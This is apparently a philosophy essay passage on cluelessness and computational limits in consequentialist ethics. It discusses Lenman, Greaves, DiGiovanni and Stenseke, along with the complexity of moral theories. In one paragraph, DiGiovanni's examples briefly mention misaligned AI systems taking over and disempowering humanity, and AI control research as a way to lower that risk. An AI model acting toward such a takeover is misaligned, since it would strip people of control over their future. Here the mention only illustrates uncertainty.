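Dr Jill can't calculate whether A or C will cure John, because her evidence doesn't settle it. With unlimited computing power, however, she could derive the expected utilities from that evidence, given a prior and a measure of value. If she aims to maximize expected utility, the obstacle is therefore a lack of computing power rather than a lack of evidence.

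The same distinction separates the chess player from the owner of the safe. The rules of chess contain everything needed to find the best move, so the beginner mainly lacks computing power. The safe's owner could have an unlimited computer and still not know the combination. Results about undecidable and NP-hard problems concern the chess player's difficulty, which faster machines would reduce, but those machines would not reveal the safe's combination.

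James Lenman's *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) describes a lack of evidence on a much larger scale. In its example, a bandit called Richard raids a German village in 100 BC and spares a pregnant woman on a whim. She is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Almost any act can affect who meets whom, and so who will exist centuries later. If the criterion counts all consequences, nobody has any idea whether Richard acted rightly.

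Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, questions whether there are facts about what would have happened after the acts that nobody performed, and so whether there is anything to be ignorant of. Any claim about which act has the best consequences, perhaps until the end of history, assumes that there are such facts, which he calls a startling presupposition. The choice formula avoids this assumption by using the probability of each history given each act. Howard-Snyder notes that if these probabilities are objective chances, they are at least as hard to discover as the consequences themselves.

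A common reply to Lenman is that unforeseeable effects cancel out. Suppose that helping a stranger brings a known benefit of 1, and that the unforeseeable effects are equally likely to add or subtract 1,000. The act is then worth 1 in expectation, although it has only about an even chance of turning out well. Greaves accepts this reply in *Cluelessness* (2016) for simple cases, in which we have no more reason to expect hidden harm than hidden benefit. Lenman finds it unsatisfying. He imagines choosing a site for the D-Day landings when the only relevant fact one knows is that one choice would lead to a dog breaking its leg. The dog's injury is a reason to avoid that site, but a very weak one compared with everything else at stake.

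Greaves thinks that other cases are harder. We sometimes have specific reasons to expect large indirect effects in both directions, and these reasons don't mirror each other. Suppose a health programme has a direct benefit of 1, and its effect on population growth will either add 50 or subtract 40. If p is the probability of the good effect, the programme is worth

1 + 50p − 40(1 − p) = 90p − 39

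The programme's value is positive only if p is above about 0.43. If the evidence supports any p between 0.3 and 0.6, that value could be anywhere from −12 to 15.

In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that every choice is like this for someone who cares impartially about all consequences. We are unaware of many possible futures, and we understand others only in outline. He therefore represents beliefs by a set of probability distributions, and counts one act as better than another only if it has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. By this rule, running the health programme is neither better nor worse than not running it, and the two aren't equally good either.

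In one of his examples, a campaign for the welfare of digital minds might prevent atrocities against AI systems that can suffer, or it might make people so sympathetic that misaligned systems could take over more easily. In another, he supposes that research on controlling AI could lower the probability of a future run by systems that have disempowered humanity by up to 2 percentage points, or raise it by up to 1. He admits that he made these figures up, and says we have no grounds for a narrower range.

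The verdict depends on which distributions the evidence rules out. In the health programme, if it ruled out values of p below 0.45, every remaining distribution would favour going ahead. DiGiovanni quotes Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who doubt that any reasonable distribution makes efforts to reduce AI risk look almost worthless. He replies that they underestimate how such efforts could backfire. He also denies that unknown considerations cancel out, because those we discover are a biased sample. People may be more likely to think of considerations that interest them or make action look good.

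DiGiovanni (2026), in a later post, *Cluelessness*, separates the argument into three premises. The first is that to prefer an act on impartial grounds, we must in some sense expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would rank it higher. The second is that we have no basis for such an expectation if our understanding is coarse enough. The third is that our understanding is that coarse. He thinks norms such as honesty and compassion can still guide us, so he doesn't conclude that nothing matters.

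An essay competition on the EA Forum in August 2026 invited people to refute this argument and received 76 entries (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). The winner, Elliott Thornley, argued that some acts can be ruled out even if DiGiovanni's premises are true. Suppose A is worth 10 under one distribution and −10 under another, B is worth −10 and 10, and C is worth −1 under both. Neither A nor B beats C under both distributions, but tossing a coin to choose between A and B is worth 0 under both, so it beats C under both. One judge found the argument neat but gave it little weight in practice, because an act that is best under one distribution may be terrible under the others. The three judges, who included DiGiovanni, said the entries hadn't significantly changed their minds.

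Unawareness is partly a computational problem. DiGiovanni notes that the number of categories of possible worlds grows exponentially with the number of features we use to describe them, so limited agents can consider only a few features. An agent able to use the Solomonoff prior would consider every computable hypothesis from the start. But it would still need a programming language to set the weights, and the choice of language could change whether the health programme is expected to do more good than harm. Unlimited computing power would therefore make the agent aware of more futures but would not always determine how to weigh them.

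### Do other moral theories need less computation?

If every moral theory leads to intractable problems, intractability is no reason to prefer one of utilitarianism's rivals. Stenseke reaches roughly this conclusion. He found that most of the problems he examined from consequentialism, deontology (the ethics of duties and rules) and virtue ethics are intractable, especially if an agent must satisfy the theory's ideal perfectly. Lindner and colleagues' test for deontological plans is fast only because somebody had already labelled the acts.

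It can be hard to work out whether duties conflict. Suppose someone has made many promises, and each gives her up to three ways to keep it, such as "I'll visit on Monday, or phone on Tuesday, or not go away at the weekend". Deciding whether she can keep them all is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly, although there is a fast method if no promise offers more than two ways. General rules can be harder still, since Alonzo Church and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every set of rules in standard first-order logic, whether a given conclusion follows from them.

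For virtue ethics, Stenseke concentrates on the difficulty of learning. Whether virtue can be learned depends on how simple the pattern of right responses is. Suppose twenty yes-or-no features describe each situation, and a child learns what is right by watching good people. If any pattern of right responses is possible, the child would have to see most of the million or so kinds of situation. If an act is right exactly when certain features are present and certain others absent, far fewer examples are enough. A standard formula from learning theory shows that 250 random examples give the child a 95 per cent chance of finding a rule that is wrong in at most a tenth of new cases.

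Despite these results, act utilitarianism is still harder to follow than deontology in everyday life. A deontologist who has made few promises can usually keep them all without much thought, and may then do as she likes. Under act utilitarianism, almost every choice has a best option, and choosing anything else is wrong. Weakening the theory to require only a good enough result may not make it easier to follow. Unless the required level of welfare is low, finding out whether any plan reaches it can be as hard as finding the best plan.

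Stenseke also proposes a moral tractability thesis, which extends to morality an idea Iris van Rooij had defended about human thought in general. If tractability constrains human moral thinking, psychologists should doubt any theory on which people routinely solve intractable moral problems, and philosophers should not expect agents to solve them. This is a plausible limit on decision procedures, and a utilitarian who accepts Bales's distinction can agree with it. It would count against the utilitarian criterion only if we also assumed that a criterion must serve as a procedure.

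The thesis also needs a suitable definition of tractability, because polynomial time is a poor guide to what people can work out. Van Rooij prefers a definition that allows computation time to grow rapidly with some feature of the problem, provided that this feature stays small in the situations people face.

### Worst cases and ordinary choices

The premise that no agent can compute the best act is stronger than anything the complexity theorems prove. For a single choice from a finite list, there is always a program that gives the right answer. If act 7 is best, a program that simply prints "7" is correct. The theorems don't rule out such a program, because they are about methods that must work for every input of a certain kind. But the agent may be unable to tell this program from one that prints "8", and is then in the same position as the person with the safe.

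Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. This follows if a perfect machine must answer every possible moral question correctly, though for the NP-hard questions it also relies on the belief that P and NP differ. The conclusion doesn't tell us how often a good machine would go wrong. The promises illustrate how much the difficulty can vary. If we generate promises at random, each with three ways to keep it, the hardest cases have about 4.27 promises for every yes-or-no choice the agent has to make. With far fewer promises, there are usually many ways to keep them all, and simple methods find one quickly.

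Actual moral choices aren't random, and they often have features that make a search easier. A decision about one family's food parcels barely affects another family's medicine, so an agent can often treat the two separately. But typical cases aren't always easy. Much of internet security relies on the belief that nearly any product of two large, randomly chosen primes is hard to factor. People can also make a moral problem hard on purpose, as when a fraudster arranges a network of companies so that no investigator can work out whom it harms.

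Many choices also look easy only because someone has already simplified them. Once Dr Jill has four options and their expected values, anyone can pick the highest. Reducing thousands of drugs to three took medical research, training and habit, and it carried some risk of leaving out the best one. The theorems about search apply to that narrowing. A utilitarian who starts from the short list has either already done the narrowing or accepted the risk.
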